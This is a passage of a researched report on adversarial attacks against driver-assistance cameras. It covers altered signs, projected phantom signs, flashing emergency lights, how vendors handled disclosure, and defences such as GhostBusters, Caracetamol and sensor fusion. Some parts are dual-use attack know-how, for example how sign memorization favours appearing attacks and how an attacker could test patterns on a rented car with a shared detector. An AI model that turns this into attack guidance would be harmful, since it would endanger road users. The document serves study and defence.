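appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

A hiding attack must work in every segment of road, while an appearing attack has to work in only one. Because researchers often measure success over stretches longer than one segment, the paper's formulas raise each measured value to the power m/n, where m is the number of segments and n is the number of measured stretches. This way, the total still covers all m segments.

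Suppose the detector can see a sign from 30 m and the car is travelling at 30 mph. If memorizing takes 0.45 seconds, the car covers 6 m in that time, which divides the 30 m into five segments. With a 50% success rate in each segment, a hiding attack, which must succeed in all five, works 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time. An appearing attack, which needs to succeed in only one, works 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% of the time. The usual measure, an average over frames, would give both attacks 50%.

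The average can mislead even when the results aren't random. In an example from Wang and colleagues' conference slides, an attack fails in every frame of one half of the approach and succeeds in every frame of the other half. The average is again 50%, but an attack meant to hide a sign from the driver never does so, while an attack meant to make a false sign appear always does.

Wang and colleagues then applied the formulas to new outdoor measurements of stop signs at distances of up to 30 m. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) and over memorization times from 0.05 to 1 second:

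| Hiding attack | Frames, model used for the design | Whole approach, same model | Frames, six other models | Whole approach, six other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two attacks that looked moderately effective when measured frame by frame succeed 6.6% of the time or less once the system's memory of detected signs is taken into account, even though the researchers had full access to the model. Jia and colleagues' attack, for example, hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 m but in only 3% between 15 and 20 m, so the detector had plenty of chances to find it at the longer distance. Zhao and colleagues' attack had no such gap and kept an estimated success rate of 45%, so memory does not defeat every hiding attack.

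Oddly, RP2 and the attack by Jia and colleagues score better on the six unfamiliar models than on the models used to make them. One possible reason is that some of the six detect altered signs poorly at any distance, which raises the attacks' average score.

### What the estimates assume

Wang and colleagues say the estimate for unfamiliar models, about 13% on average, is close to the 6.67% they measured on cars, and take this as support for the role of memory. The comparison is loose because the estimate assumes ordinary road speeds, while the cars drove at 5 mph. Under the formula, if memorizing a sign takes one second and an attack hides the sign in 90% of each segment, the attack succeeds over a 30 m approach 79% of the time at 30 mph and 24% of the time at 5 mph.

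The memorization time, t, matters even more. Wang and colleagues know only that one second is enough for three of the cars. If 0.05 seconds were enough, the same attack would succeed less than 1% of the time at 30 mph. The average over the whole range hides that the result depends largely on t, which is unknown.

The formula also treats the segments as independent, which they probably aren't, because light that helps or hinders a pattern will tend to do so throughout an approach. If all five segments in the worked example succeeded or failed together, hiding and appearing attacks would both succeed half the time. Real success rates presumably lie between 3% and 50% for hiding attacks and between 50% and 97% for appearing attacks. With equal success rates per segment, hiding can never be the easier task, because an attack that works in every segment also works in at least one.

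For appearing attacks, the formula leaves out when the false sign appears. When Wang and colleagues tested Zhao and colleagues' nested design, it raised the per-frame success rate by 22 percentage points but the estimate for the whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%. They conclude that such refinements have little practical value, which is reasonable if the car only displays a symbol. A car that brakes for stop signs must detect the false sign early enough to stop, which is why the nested poster never stopped the simulated car in the DiffSign study.

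The outcome of misclassification is harder to predict because it depends on how the car handles a sign that it reads differently from far away and up close. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work while the car is still far from the sign. If a later reading replaces the first, a speed limit attack has to work in the last few metres, and a stop sign attack might make the car alternate between showing the driver the right sign and the wrong one. Wang and colleagues left this for a separate study.

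Jia and colleagues' attack changed the reading of a speed-limit sign from 40 to 60. When the sign was mounted high, the attack worked better from far away than from nearby. It would therefore suit a car that keeps its first reading, but it would often fail on one that updates the reading as it gets closer.

### False signs on production cars

If memory helps appearing attacks, they should transfer to cars more easily than hiding attacks, and the available test results are consistent with this. The DiffSign posters succeeded in 97% of runs on two production cars, and most of the pictures Sato and colleagues generated also worked on a Tesla.

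These results are weaker support than they seem. Two of the DiffSign researchers, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, also worked on the four-car study, so the studies are not independent. The four-car study covered only hiding attacks, and the DiffSign team tried none on its cars. The gap between 97% and 6.67% could therefore come from the type of attack, the cars, the newer design method or all of them.

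The DiffSign paper also relies on spatial memorization to defend its weakest result. The false stop sign worked in only 48% of frames at night, but the researchers argue that memorization would raise this to 100% for the system as a whole. With five independent segments the formula gives 96%, so the argument is reasonable for a car that shares this design. But the researchers tested the two production cars only on a sunny afternoon.

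### Cars that share a supplier

Two cars from different brands may contain the same detector because both carmakers bought it from the same supplier. An attack that works on one would then probably work on the other, if their cameras deliver similar pictures. An attacker would not need a pattern that transfers between different models, and could rent one car, test patterns on it in private, and use the successful ones against other cars with the same software. The trials would not require access to the software, but they would be slow, since Wang and colleagues' timings imply at most about 20 runs an hour.

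No published study has turned up that compares cars of different brands known to share one perception system, so the available evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues do not name the suppliers of their four cars, and because they agreed to keep the cars anonymous, others cannot check whether any two have the same supplier. Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps.

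McAfee's 2020 test is still the best evidence on whether an attack on one generation of Mobileye's hardware works on another. An older camera misread a taped speed limit sign, and a newer one did not make the same error. Testing one altered sign can't show whether the two generations share other errors. McAfee had developed the attack on the older camera, and a pattern developed on the newer one might have worked on that camera.

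Nobody seems to have published a test of the same altered signs on several generations of Mobileye cameras. In projection experiments, another Mobileye product, the 630 PRO, accepted flat images as signs, but the researchers used different attacks from McAfee's.

The comparison between Tesla and Mobileye comes from the same phantom experiments, in which both systems accepted a stop sign that appeared briefly on a screen. The image was an ordinary picture of a stop sign, which any sign detector has to learn to recognize, so its success on both systems is weak evidence that they share software. A computed pattern depends on more specific weaknesses, and it works on another system only if that system has them too.

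Sun and colleagues, who steered simulated cars off their routes with patches on the car in front, studied whether a software update would stop the attack. They designed patches on one version of the research driving model TCP and tested them on another, which had the same type of image-processing network but differed in the parts that turn its output into driving commands. They also tested a copy that they had trained further on new data. The hijack succeeded in every run of this small test. An update that changes only the later stages, or adds a little training, may therefore leave a weakness in place. It is unknown whether the same is true of a carmaker's updates, since a supplier may retrain its detector on far more data or replace it.

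Cars that share a detector may also differ in how they remember signs. If a sticker hides a stop sign from the shared detector in half of the segments of an approach, a car that memorizes signs would miss it 3% of the time, by the formula for five segments. A car with the same detector that displayed only what it detected in the last segment would miss it half the time. It is unclear from public documents whether Mobileye or the carmaker decides how long a car remembers a sign.

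Driver-assistance systems can also differ in the sensors they use alongside cameras. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares the sensors in several companies' systems and warns that differences in sensor fusion and redundancy complicate standard security tests. Sensors can differ even within one supplier's range, as Mobileye sells camera systems with and without radar.

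Results can differ within a single car, even when its system is attributed to one supplier. C2 missed altered stop signs but recognised every altered speed limit sign. The two functions may use different networks or thresholds, or the patterns used on the speed limit signs may have been less effective.

The way attacks transfer could help show which cars share a detector. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* notes that transfer can reveal the design behind an unknown model. Testers could show the same large set of altered signs to several cars and compare the errors. Two cars that fail on the same few signs and pass the rest probably have related software. The set would need many signs that fool some cars and not others, but only two of the 12 altered signs in Wang and colleagues' study did. C3 and C4 both resisted all six patterns in that study, which could mean that they share a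 detector or that they have unrelated detectors that are both hard to fool.

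## How weaknesses are reported and how companies answer

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually report it privately to the maker and publish it after an agreed time. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, began with ordinary software, and carmakers and their suppliers now accept such reports about vehicles. Several of the teams that fooled car cameras followed it. Companies thanked some of them for their work and told others that they had found no vulnerability. The procedure works well for programming mistakes, but these are seldom the reason a camera can be fooled.

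### The route for an ordinary software flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw, such as a malformed wireless message that lets an outsider run programs on a car's touchscreen computer, can report it to the manufacturer's security team. Mobileye's *Report a Vulnerability* lists what a report should include, namely the affected products and versions, a detailed description, and information on known exploits (working methods of attack). Tesla's *Product Security* also requires a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works. Under Tesla's policy, researchers have seven days to report a flaw that extends beyond the car they registered for the research.

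The security team then reproduces the attack and corrects the faulty code while the researcher keeps the flaw private. Tesla asks for "a reasonable time" to do this. Other organisations set a deadline, such as the 90 days in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which gives the company time to work but stops it from delaying indefinitely. The company then sends the correction to customers and publishes an advisory, a notice that names the affected versions and the corrected one.

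Most published flaws also get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name. Only authorised organisations can assign these numbers. One is the Automotive Security Research Group (ASRG), which also checks reports and mediates between researchers and manufacturers. Researchers can report through ASRG anonymously, which helps those who fear a lawsuit or an angry employer.

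Some companies pay for reports through a bug bounty. Tesla runs its programme on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform. The maximum reward was $15,000 in 2019, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, and is now $100,000, according to Tesla's undated programme update, *NEW REWARDS section on the brief*. The top tier covers attacks such as remotely running one's own code on the Autopilot computer.

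Tesla also promises that if researchers follow its rules, it will not sue them or report them to the police. Researchers keep a car's warranty if Tesla has approved them in advance and they have registered the car for research, but the warranty does not cover damage from their software changes. If the research breaks the car's software, Tesla makes reasonable efforts to restore it.

Carmakers also exchange information about cyber threats with other members of the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC). Outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular weakness has been shared there.

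### Where a fooled camera fits badly

Security teams have difficulty finding the mistake behind a visual attack. If a sticker makes a car misread a speed limit, the program has run as its engineers wrote it, and the cause lies in millions of numbers that the network learned from photographs. Nassi and colleagues say on their project page that their projected images, which they call phantoms, are "definitely not bugs" and that nobody can patch them by adding an "if" statement, as programmers often do with ordinary flaws.

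The report should also name the affected versions, but someone testing a rented car rarely knows them. The researcher knows the model, the year and perhaps the latest software update number, but none of these identifies the sign detector inside the car. openpilot is an exception because its code is public, so Sato and colleagues could say which versions their road patch worked against.

It is also unclear who should get the report. McAfee wrote to both Tesla, which built the car, and Mobileye, which built the camera system. Tesla reserves the right to forward a report to another vendor without consulting the researcher, which helps if the fault lies with one known supplier. But a pattern designed on a public model may fool cars from several makers, and the researcher may have tested only one of them. Feldman and colleagues told seven companies and the American regulator NHTSA about the effect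 of emergency lights, even though the detectors that failed were public ones that possibly none of the companies use.

Assigning CVE numbers raises the same problem. A number for each sticker that fools a detector would be pointless, since anyone with a surrogate model can produce another. A single number for neural networks' vulnerability to designed patterns would cover nearly every camera system on sale, so an owner would learn nothing from it about a particular car.

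Finally, no one can fully test a correction to a detector. After fixing the wireless flaw, a programmer can check that the software now rejects every message of the wrong length. Engineers who retrain a detector until it reads the altered sign correctly have dealt with that alteration and perhaps similar ones, but they can test only a tiny sample of the possible alterations. A sticker divided into 20 by 20 squares, each black or white, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰, before counting colours, positions and lighting.

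Under *Additional Rules and Out of Scope*, from the large car-parts supplier Marelli, researchers may publish details of a flaw only after Marelli confirms that it has completed the repair. If there is no completion date, they may not publish at all. This is strict but workable for an ordinary flaw, but it could permanently prevent researchers from publishing details of a weakness that nobody can fully remove. Marelli also excludes speculative reports of theoretical damage without evidence that an attacker could exploit the flaw, which could rule out studies that tested only public detectors.

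A fixed deadline keeps a weakness from staying secret indefinitely, but people who set one assume that the company will use the time to prepare a fix. McAfee reported its findings to Tesla on 27 September 2019 and to Mobileye on 3 October. It published them on 19 February 2020, 145 and 139 days later, well past its own 90-day deadline. By then, neither company had said that it planned to change the existing systems.

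### Six cases and the replies

The table shows what happened after six of the best-known studies. "None found" means that no public reply or announcement was found, though the company may have answered in private.

| Study and publication | Whom the researchers told | Company's reply | Fix announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Keen Security Lab: stickers on the road, March 2019 | Tesla | Tesla: not "a real-world concern", because the driver can override Autopilot | None found |
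| McAfee: tape on a speed limit sign, February 2020 | Tesla and Mobileye, September and October 2019 | Both thanked McAfee; Mobileye said newer cameras handle such cases | No plans for the existing system |
| Nassi and colleagues: projections and billboards, 2020 | Tesla and Mobileye, May to October 2019 | Mobileye: "no vulnerability, no flaw"; Tesla declined to comment | None found |
| Sato and colleagues: road patch against openpilot, 2020 | No record found | None found from comma.ai | None found |
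| Wang and colleagues: altered signs and four cars, February 2025 | The makers of all four cars | None found; the companies and the researchers agreed to keep the cars anonymous | None found |
| Feldman and colleagues: emergency lights, 2025 | NHTSA, Tesla, "manufacturer C" and five dashcam makers | Tesla: outside its bounty, but glad to know; the paper was still awaiting the other companies' replies | None found |

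Keen Lab reported both kinds of flaw to Tesla, so its case shows most clearly how the type of flaw affects the company's response. In 2018 the lab presented a way to break into Autopilot remotely, and it says Tesla fixed the flaws immediately after receiving the report. When the lab published its gamepad attack in 2019, Tesla replied that security updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main flaw before the lab reported it.

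Tesla responded quite differently to the findings about the stickers and about an image that switched on the windscreen wipers. It objected that the lab had shown the wiper image on a television directly in front of the windscreen, that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta, and that drivers could work the wipers by hand. Normile (2019), in *The Week in Tesla News*, quotes a fuller statement in which Tesla said that the report did not qualify for a reward but had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort and skill". The South China Morning Post reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote "Solid work by Keen, as usual". The remark did not single out the lane finding, so it is weak evidence that he disagreed with his company about it.

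Tesla acknowledged McAfee's findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research, said owners of the tested cars could not upgrade to the newer hardware. As a result, only people who bought a newer car got Mobileye's improvement.

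The researchers kept Mobileye and Tesla informed about the phantom attacks over several months. According to the researchers, quoted in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye replied that the device "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". Tesla declined to comment, citing the experimental stop sign feature that the team had switched on.

comma.ai's general position is on record, though it isn't a reply to the road patch study. The company's FAQ *What is openpilot?* tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and be ready to take control at all times, and explains that the software monitors the driver and disengages if the driver is distracted.

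Tesla told the researchers who studied emergency vehicle lights that "adversarial modifications to the environment are outside the scope of our bug bounty program", and that it appreciated hearing of new developments. It did not answer WIRED's questions about an earlier version of the study, which used only the dashcams. Tesla had disbanded its press office in 2021, according to WIRED's article, which Ben-Gurion University reposted as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*. The five dashcam makers did not answer WIRED either. The lack of replies to WIRED is weak evidence of what the companies' engineers knew.

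The last column of the table needs similar caution, because a carmaker can retrain its detector and update its cars over the air without mentioning any study. Some of these weaknesses may have disappeared that way. Ben Nassi, who worked on both the phantom and the emergency light studies, told WIRED that he did not know whether the lights were still a problem for Teslas. Without an advisory, an outsider can find out only by repeating the test.

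### What the reporting programmes cover

Tesla's bounty update offers no reward for "confusing Autopilot by modifying the environment, such as adding lines to the road". Tesla calls these "CWE-XKCD-1958 attacks", a joke that combines Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a real catalogue of types of software flaw, with number 1958 of the webcomic xkcd. In that comic, a character worries that someone could crash self-driving cars by painting false lines on a road, then realises that this would also work on human drivers and that the main protection is that most people aren't murderers.

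Tesla seems to have made the exclusion explicit at some point. An older copy of its programme page excludes only findings typical of websites and ordinary software, and says that Tesla will decide rewards for vehicle flaws case by case. Tesla had already refused Keen Lab a reward in 2019, so the newer wording may only record existing practice. Even without the exclusion, many camera attacks would earn little, because Tesla may cut the reward if an attack is unreliable or needs unusual conditions.

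The limits of the legal protection matter more to researchers than the money. Tesla restricts security research to the "security mechanisms" of certain software and of the control units it develops. Someone who puts an altered sign in front of a car on private land doesn't break into anything and probably needs no such protection. It is less clear whether the protection covers a researcher who opens up the Autopilot computer to study how it finds lane lines, as Jing and colleagues did, since lane detection isn't a security mechanism. That kind of access lets researchers find out why a camera system fails.

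Mobileye's reporting page mentions neither a reward nor an exclusion for visual tricks. In *Security and Compliance*, the company encourages researchers to report "any potential vulnerabilities" and says it handles them within set time limits. Those limits apply to a misread sign only if Mobileye considers it a vulnerability, which it did not in the phantom case.

ASRG's stated scope is broader. It includes connected vehicles and embedded systems, the computers built into other equipment. It excludes physical attacks only if they require disassembly, which putting a sticker on a sign does not. But the scope doesn't mention cameras or learned models, so a researcher would have to ask whether ASRG would assign a number to such a finding.

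### Is it a vulnerability?

Mobileye objected that McAfee's taped sign could confuse a person too. It also said that it did not regard tricking the camera as an attack and that the camera was not designed for autonomous driving, which would also rely on crowdsourced maps and other data. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, told FreightWaves that the Keen Lab stickers were like a booby trap. He thought the findings might justify some changes by Tesla, but he saw neither a software bug nor a hardware limitation, and he doubted that anyone could set a sensible limit on this kind of interference.

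McAfee had anticipated the objection that altered signs would fool people too. According to The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going On in That Video of a Tesla Being Tricked Into Speeding by Black Tape*, the team looked for changes that would still let a person easily read the sign as 35. McAfee says many people who saw the taped sign did not notice the change. The objection is weaker still for infrared light, which drivers can't see, and for the DiffSign posters, which most people in a survey did not take for real signs. If someone removes a stop sign, though, people and cameras both miss it, and it would be odd to call that a flaw in the car. A case deserves a carmaker's attention when an attentive person would read the scene correctly and the car does not.

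Tesla relies more on the driver's responsibility. At Level 2 the human is still driving, and in the McAfee test the driver had to double-tap a lever to make the car adopt the false limit and could brake at any time. Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee did not consider the issue a serious risk to motorists. But this defense works only if drivers are watching. After a three-year investigation of Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and the investigation led to a large recall. A driver who has stopped watching can't protect against a false lane line, especially when the car can reach the edge of its lane in about a second.

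Tesla also argues, through its xkcd label, that anyone who wants to cause a crash has simpler means. This is probably true today, since dropping an object from a bridge takes no knowledge of neural networks. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in Keen Lab's report, but that is the company's own claim, and a driver whose car swerved at a faint mark on the road might never learn why. McAfee, too, called its work "highly academic at this time". Povolny answered in Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* by looking 10 to 20 years ahead, to machines that act without human oversight. A billboard that affects every passing car of one type would also be a different kind of threat from an object dropped on a single car.

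When Keen Lab defended its conclusions, it avoided the word "vulnerability" and spoke of "potential product defects". That may be the better description, because several of these failures need no attacker. Emergency lights flashing at night can cause one, and a striped fence can confuse stereo cameras. A company can reasonably say that such a failure isn't a security flaw, but it then has to deal with it as a safety problem, and declining the security report doesn't do that.

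Tesla's refusal to pay is easier to defend than its dismissal of the findings. A bounty pays for flaws that the company can fix one at a time. If each new sticker earned a reward, a researcher with a surrogate model could produce claims faster than Tesla could judge them, and the payments would do little to improve the cars. But Tesla could still use reports it doesn't pay for. It could collect camera failures, test them on current software and publish which ones it has dealt with, without calling any of them a vulnerability.

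### Unnamed cars

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the secrecy ends when the researcher publishes, and the advisory names the product. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the products. They hid their four cars in a list of five, which they describe as the least anonymity that would protect the companies.

Leaving the cars unnamed gives some protection against attackers, though not much. Without further information, each of the five models has a one in five chance of being C2, the car that missed altered stop signs, and published details about which signs each car recognises may let an informed reader narrow this down. Still, the paper identifies the two combinations of attack and surrogate model that worked, so the car's name is the main thing an attacker lacks. Anonymity also keeps a company from being singled out in the headlines because researchers happened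 to rent its car, when many untested models might have done no better. It probably makes manufacturers more willing to talk to researchers too, though nobody seems to have measured that.

Because the paper doesn't name the five models, their owners can't learn whether their cars miss altered stop signs, whether an update has changed that, or whether they should take more care at junctions. Other researchers can't retest C2 a year later to see if its maker acted on the report. Another carmaker that uses the same detector will hear of the problem only if C2's maker, the supplier or a body such as Auto-ISAC passes it on. A regulator could ask the researchers or the companies for the name, but can't match the finding with complaints or crashes using the paper alone.

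Leaving cars unnamed also distorts the public record. Keen Lab, McAfee and Nassi and colleagues all named Tesla, while the new 2021 car in Jia and colleagues' test, the two cars in the DiffSign study and Feldman and colleagues' "manufacturer C" remain unidentified. The published cases show only that researchers have tested Teslas often and named them when they did, but they give the impression that Teslas are the cars most easily fooled.

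One compromise is a deadline, which security researchers already use. They could give the names to the regulator at once and to the public after a fixed period, such as a year, or sooner if the manufacturer shows that the reported patterns no longer work. Some cars would still be vulnerable at publication, as the 2016 Teslas were when McAfee published, but their owners would at least know to read the signs themselves.

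## How weaknesses are fixed, and what the fixes achieve

A carmaker or supplier can make a camera harder to fool by retraining its detector, by checking each detection against other evidence, or by limiting what the car does when the camera is its only evidence. None of these changes stops every attack, and most have drawbacks in ordinary traffic.

| Fix | Who makes the change | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
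|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the detector on attack images | Whoever trained it, often a supplier | New errors on ordinary scenes | Attacks unlike the training images |
| Wait until a detection has lasted longer | Whoever writes the tracking software | Later warnings and braking | Stickers, posters and other attacks that stay in place |
| Compare detections with a map | The carmaker and the map's provider | Errors at roadworks and new signs | False pedestrians and vehicles |
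| Add radar or lidar | The carmaker, when it builds the car | Extra hardware, and false alarms or misses when sensors disagree | Altered signs |
| Filter out infrared light | The camera's maker | Weaker pictures in the dark | Attacks in visible light |
| Limit the car's response | The carmaker | Weaker reactions to real hazards | Hiding attacks |

### Retraining and flare removal

Retraining is most promising when the problem is narrow and engineers can collect or imitate examples of it, as with emergency lights at night. Feldman and colleagues designed a defence called Caracetamol for the failures they had measured. Night photographs of flashing lights are scarce, so they drew artificial red and blue flares at random places on about 27,500 night scenes from a public driving dataset. They retrained three public detectors on these pictures and ordinary daytime ones. They also trained another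 network to remove flare from a picture before it reaches the detector.

In the full design, the retrained detector works on the cleaned picture while the original detector works on the untouched one, and a last step combines their results. This keeps anything the original detector would have found. The researchers tested the new parts on frames from a collection of 243 YouTube videos of emergency vehicles and measured the detectors' average confidence that a vehicle was there:

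| Detector | Original | Retrained | Retrained, with flare removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The paper's headline gain of 0.20 is the average for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. It leaves out SSD, which became less confident with retraining alone. The averages also don't show that retraining alone cut the share of YOLOv3's detections with confidence above 0.7 from 33% to 1%, even though it raised the share above 0.5 from 51% to 89%. A car with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore have discarded nearly all of YOLOv3's detections. Flare removal raised the share above 0.7 to 63% and the share above 0.5 to 100%. The test may have favoured the flare remover, because about 1,000 of the remover's training pictures came from the same video collection as the test pictures.

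Removing flare is not enough. With four existing flare-removal methods, Faster R-CNN's average confidence was between 0.44 and 0.59, lower than with untreated pictures, and YOLOv3 did no better than before. These methods aim to make pictures look clean to people, which does not necessarily help a detector. Three of the four also needed about 70 ms or more per picture on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, while a camera running at 36 frames a second delivers a new picture every 28 ms.

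Caracetamol is faster. Feldman and colleagues report 30 to 50 frames a second, although Faster R-CNN with flare removal ran at only 27 on the RTX 3090. These timings cover flare removal and one detector. If a car's computer also had to run the original YOLOv3 in sequence, each frame would take about 47 ms on that card, so it would process 21 frames a second. Cars use different chips, so the relative increase in running time is a better guide. Flare removal added 15% to 25% to the detectors' time.

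The researchers did not measure false alarms or test an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could try different lamps and flash patterns until one defeats the retrained detector, since one set of lamps disturbed Faster R-CNN far more than another in the researchers' measurements. They argue that nobody can add a computed pattern to emergency lights, but this attack would not need one.

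Adversarial training, which means retraining a detector on attack images, covers a smaller share of possible attacks when attackers can vary them more. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes an attack that fooled detectors of several designs with anamorphic pictures, which are distorted to look like a solid vehicle from one viewpoint. Different viewpoints and surfaces need different distortions, and the researchers conclude that adversarial training cannot cover the full range.

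### The phantom detector

Another approach leaves the sign detector alone and adds a second check on what it finds. Nassi and colleagues, who fooled a Tesla with projections and a doctored advertisement, proposed GhostBusters, a set of four small networks that each examine one property of a detected sign:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign masked out and judges whether a sign belongs there.
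- The surface network receives the sign in colour, which can reveal bricks or leaves showing through a projection.
- The light network receives only the sign's brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one.
- The depth network receives a map of how each part of the picture moved between frames. When a car drives past a real scene, near objects shift more than distant ones, while everything on a flat surface shifts together.

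A fifth network combines the four results. The researchers kept the properties separate because a single network would mostly learn the easiest clue, brightness, and an attacker would then need to imitate only brightness.

The researchers trained the GhostBusters networks on signs filmed at night on city streets and on signs projected onto nine kinds of surface. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting a real sign, compared with 97.6% for a single network. Phantoms fooled seven public sign detectors 81% to 99.7% of the time without GhostBusters, and less than 1% of the time on average with it. The check added a negligible delay of 1.2 ms per sign on a desktop graphics card.

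The absence of false alarms in the test is only limited reassurance. Even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, a true error rate of one in 1,700 could still have produced no errors. At that rate, a driver who passes 50 signs a day would have a real one rejected about once a month, and some of those would be stop signs.

Unlike Caracetamol, GhostBusters has been tested against attacks designed to beat it. Nassi and colleagues tried eight white-box methods, and the combined networks were more accurate than the individual ones by an average of more than 50%. Such methods normally alter image files, whereas a projector cannot control every pixel the camera records, so the test was in one respect harsher than a real attack. The results show that combining the networks helps, but not that the combination is hard to beat.

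GhostBusters was trained on signs, not on pedestrians like the one that made the Tesla brake. It would probably do worse against a printed fake sign on a pole, which reflects light normally, stands in a plausible place and is as flat as a real sign. It cannot help when a sticker hides a sign from the detector, because it checks only what the detector has already found. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye appears to have announced that it uses GhostBusters.

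### Time, maps and limits on the car's response

Software can also require a sign to stay in view for longer before the car responds. If the Tesla in the phantom experiments had needed to see a sign for a full second, the half-second stop sign in the advertisement would not have stopped it. But a car at 100 km/h that waited a second before braking for a real pedestrian would travel 28 m in that time. A speed limit display can wait that long, since EU rules allow two seconds after the car passes the sign.

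The longer the software waits before accepting a sign, the easier the sign is to hide. If the detector had to find a sign in every frame for a second, an attack that worked in one frame out of 36 would keep a stop sign off the display. Keeping signs in memory makes them harder to hide.

A map can supply a stop sign the camera missed, or cast doubt on a limit of 85 mph where the map gives 35. The carmaker has to decide which source takes priority. If the map does, the car will ignore new signs and temporary limits at roadworks. If the camera does, the map gives no protection against false signs. A car could also follow whichever limit is lower, as Zimmer and colleagues expect. That would prevent attacks that make the car speed up, but not attacks that make it drive very slowly on a fast road.

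Carmakers can limit how strongly the car responds to a detection without changing the detector, which matters when a supplier controls perception. Cruise control could ask the driver to confirm any large rise in the speed limit, and the car could brake gently for objects that only the camera has detected. If it braked at 3 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², which is roughly full emergency braking, a phantom lasting half a second would slow the car by about 5 km/h instead of 14. But if the object were a real pedestrian, the car would need 32 m to stop from 50 km/h instead of 12.

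### Radar and lidar as a check on the camera

The value of a second sensor depends on how the software combines it with the camera. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 2% of real obstacles and each report a false obstacle 1% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A car that brakes only when both detect something will miss about 4% of real obstacles and brake falsely 0.01% of the time. A car that brakes when either detects something will miss 0.04% and brake falsely about 2% of the time.

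If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, an attacker can prevent braking by hiding the obstacle from the camera. If one sensor is enough, an attacker can make the car brake by projecting an image of a pedestrian, as happened with the Tesla that had radar.

Real systems use more elaborate rules. Khan, Islam and Hasan distinguish early fusion, which joins the sensors' data before a network searches it for objects, from late fusion, in which each sensor has its own detector and software matches the results. To match them, the software can project the lidar's box onto the camera picture and compare it with the camera's box:

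overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the software treats the two boxes as the same object.

The survey cites attacks that get past such checks. The "frustum attacks" developed by Hallyburton and colleagues use false lidar data that is consistent with the camera image. The box a camera system draws around an object gives its direction but not its exact distance, so false lidar points at various distances in that direction all fall within the box and appear to confirm it. Zhu and colleagues used physical objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

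Khan, Islam and Hasan also simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals. They report that it created false objects with high confidence and that defences designed for one sensor would not detect them. The simulation was entirely digital, so it does not show that anyone could aim both signals at a moving car. Only a few of the 48 studies in their survey concern sensor fusion, so successful attacks on fusion systems may be rare partly because few have been tried.

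Fusion still makes false obstacles harder to create, at least where the sensors must agree, because a projector is much simpler than equipment that deceives a lidar. But a software update cannot add a sensor to a car. Many driver-assistance systems have a single camera and new hardware would be costly, so Feldman and colleagues restricted themselves to software.

### How a fix reaches cars

Tesla trains its own detector and can send a new version to its cars over the air. In its 2023 Autopilot recall, which also used over-the-air updates, Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) by 28 January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This count shows how many cars received the software, but not how well it worked.

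A supplier's improvement has to pass through more companies before it reaches cars. Mobileye would have to retrain its detector, the parts manufacturer that builds the camera unit might have to adapt it, and the carmaker would have to test it in each model and release it. The process can stop at any step, for instance if the new detector needs a faster chip or the carmaker no longer wants to pay for work on an old model. There seems to be no public count of the cars with Mobileye cameras that have received a new detector.

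There is little public evidence that newer Mobileye versions resist attacks better. It comes mainly from McAfee's limited test with one taped sign and from Mobileye's own statement. The improvement also came with new hardware, so older cars did not get it.

### Tesla's emergency-light update

In a letter dated 31 August, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that it was investigating crashes at scenes attended by emergency services. It knew of twelve that involved Autopilot or Tesla's adaptive cruise control. In late September, Tesla sent an update to some of its models. On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) wrote that the update's stated purpose was for cars with Autopilot engaged to detect flashing emergency lights in low light, alert the driver and change speed.

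A car that recognises flashing lights can slow down even if flare hides the vehicle carrying them. An attacker might also be able to slow passing cars by setting up flashing lamps beside the road, though nobody seems to have tested this.

In the October letter, NHTSA asked Tesla whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, why. Under American law, a manufacturer that issues an update to reduce a defect must file a recall notice if the defect poses an unreasonable safety risk. The agency also asked which models had received the update, why any car could not accept it, and whether the update would have changed the earlier crashes.

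No independent test of the update seems to have appeared. Feldman and colleagues' study is not one, because they had no access to Tesla's own detector.

### The 2023 Autopilot recall

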